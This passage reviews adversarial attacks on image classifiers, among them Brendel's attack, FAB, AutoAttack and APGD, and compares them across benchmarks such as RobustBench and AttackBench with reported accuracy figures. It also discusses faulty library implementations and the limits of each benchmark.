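Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on six networks, five of them defended. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it found a median L2 distortion of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network, the three attacks were almost equal, at 0.72 to 0.75. In L2, Brendel's attack usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries to the network. Making its step limit a hundred times too large or too small changed the results by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in Carlini–Wagner's settings worsened that attack's results by almost half.

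FAB's tests covered six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 budgets each. With 100 random restarts, FAB lowered average accuracy to 35.6%, compared with 44.9% for PGD and 45.1% for Carlini–Wagner. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten restarts, PGD lowered accuracy slightly more than FAB did, to 31.8% compared with 33.2%.

FAB is also unaffected if a defence multiplies all the logits by a constant, because this doesn't move the plane. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but only 0.3% under FAB. Dividing its logits by a million alone cut its accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered that to 2.5%.

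### AutoAttack

No single attack works well against every network, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The user doesn't have to set step sizes or other parameters.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set points, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using cross-entropy for all of them. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

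One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, and the other aims at nine wrong classes in turn with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged, so a defence can't flatten the loss by scaling them. The third attack is targeted FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

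Results for three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why the combination helps. The figures are accuracies under attack, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. The second row is the defence whose logits were too large for PGD, and the third is a defence that switches off all but the strongest units in each layer.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
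|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Large logits | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Strongest units only | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

In the last row, FAB failed on every image that the network originally classified correctly, so its resistance to gradient masking has limits. The random search did best because it doesn't depend on the gradient.

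AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure on 48 of 49 published networks without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of Rony and colleagues' DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 67.6% to 66.4% at an L2 budget of 0.5. No BP-trained network was among the 49.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, supplemented by attacks designed for each defence. That seems right, because designers can tailor a defence to a fixed set of attacks.

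### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of defended networks built on AutoAttack. It uses one perturbation budget per norm and dataset, for example 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. The organisers run the tests themselves. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the site also shows that lower figure, and it flags networks for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

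The ranking excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every input. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test for them is reliable. Excluding them makes the ranking more trustworthy for the networks it accepts, but the ranking can't show whether an excluded defence works.

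The fixed distortion budget is another limitation. A network that remains accurate at a budget of 0.5 may lose most of its accuracy at 0.6, which a minimum-distortion attack such as DDN or BP would reveal.

### What equal budgets change

*AttackBench* ranks attacks rather than networks, which RobustBench ranks. It covers 102 implementations and allows each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, usually enough for 1,000 gradient calls. For fixed-budget attacks, it automatically searches for the smallest perturbation budget that works, and the passes used in this search count towards the limit.

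The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the combined best of all the attacks tested. Let $\rho$ be the network's accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined attacks have fooled it on every image. Plot accuracy against budget up to $\varepsilon_0$, and let $A$ be the area under one attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the combined curve. The score is then

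$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that matches the smallest known distortion on every image scores 100%. For example, if $\rho$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are both 1 and the combined area is 0.3, an attack with an area of 0.4 scores 86%.

The table shows L2 scores on three of the CIFAR-10 networks, using the best implementation of each attack. The defence in the last column keeps only the strongest units.

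| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| I-FGSM (L2 version) | 97.4% | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| FGSM (L2 version) | 45.5% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

With this much computation, the top five attacks, including two from 2016 that did badly in BP's benchmark, are within about two points of each other on the first two networks. So the large gaps in that benchmark probably come more from the short runs and the settings than from any lasting weakness in the older attacks. The attacks differ much more on the network with obscured gradients. FAB's 50.0% there comes from a version that fooled almost no images beyond the network's ordinary errors, so even that score looks too high. Its other two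 versions scored below 2%.

On average across the five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tie for first in L2 with 92.9%. In L-infinity, two versions of APGD lead with 97.6% and 97.5%, and I-FGSM is third with 94.6%. DDN also comes first in L2 on ImageNet.

*AttackBench* ranks three of its own team's attacks highly: DDN, designed by Rony, one of the two lead authors, and σ-zero and FMN, designed by other members. But APGD, which came from a different group, does about as well as DDN. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the results.

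*AttackBench* doesn't require valid image files, so an attack that rounds its images gets a lower score and no credit for the rounding. This would put BP at a disadvantage if anyone entered it. A second version of DDN, from the library that Rony co-wrote, apparently leaves out the rounding step. It scored 98.0% on the undefended network, compared with 93.3% for the standard version.

### Faulty implementations

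The same attack can score very differently in different implementations. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the L2 version of I-FGSM scored 97.4% in the Foolbox library and 34.2% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). For APGD in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the average score was 90.9% with the original code but about 26% in ART. The ART version makes five random starts where the original makes one, so it uses up its passes before trying smaller budgets.

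The choice of loss can matter as much. On ImageNet, APGD's L2 score was 95.9% in Rony's library, which uses the logit-ratio loss by default, and 36.2% with the original code, which used cross-entropy.

Brendel and colleagues' attack finished among the worst, again probably because of a fault in the implementation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Foolbox version made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it evidently never got past looking for a starting image. Its recorded success rate was 5.4%, about the share of images the network misclassifies without any attack. On another network, where it did compute gradients, it scored 90.7% in L-infinity. The original code has a related fault and crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting image for every input.

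Errors like these make a defence look strong. A researcher who tested a network only with ART's APGD could report it as far more robust than it is, even though readers would expect a thorough test from the attack's name.

### What researchers use now

In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that four attacks consistently lead *AttackBench*: σ-zero for changing few pixels, DDN for L2, APGD, and PDPGD. PDPGD, introduced in 2021, balances loss against distortion as it runs and is faster than APGD, especially on large images. The team keeps an online ranking that others can add new attacks to, and advises checking any library's code before relying on it.

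AutoAttack remains the usual choice for testing defences. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. PGD is still common for adversarial training, where speed matters more than finding the last few errors.

Much weaker tests are also still in use. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and calls it the most widely used adversarial evaluation method in the literature. That may well be true, since FGSM needs only one gradient call and a few lines of code. But a network can resist FGSM and still fail against an attack that takes a few more steps, as Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2016, so passing an FGSM test is weak evidence of robustness.

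BP is not part of AutoAttack, and *AttackBench* did not test it. *AttackBench* also omits L-BFGS, momentum iterative FGSM and RMSG, and it lists JSMA without a published score. RoBIC, a later benchmark by Maho and colleagues, uses a modified BP, but one of its designers also helped design the original attack. The evidence that BP beats DDN at 20 gradient calls therefore still comes largely from tests by BP's own designers. The obvious check would be to compare BP with FAB, FMN and a properly tuned DDN, all limited to 20 calls and rounded images.
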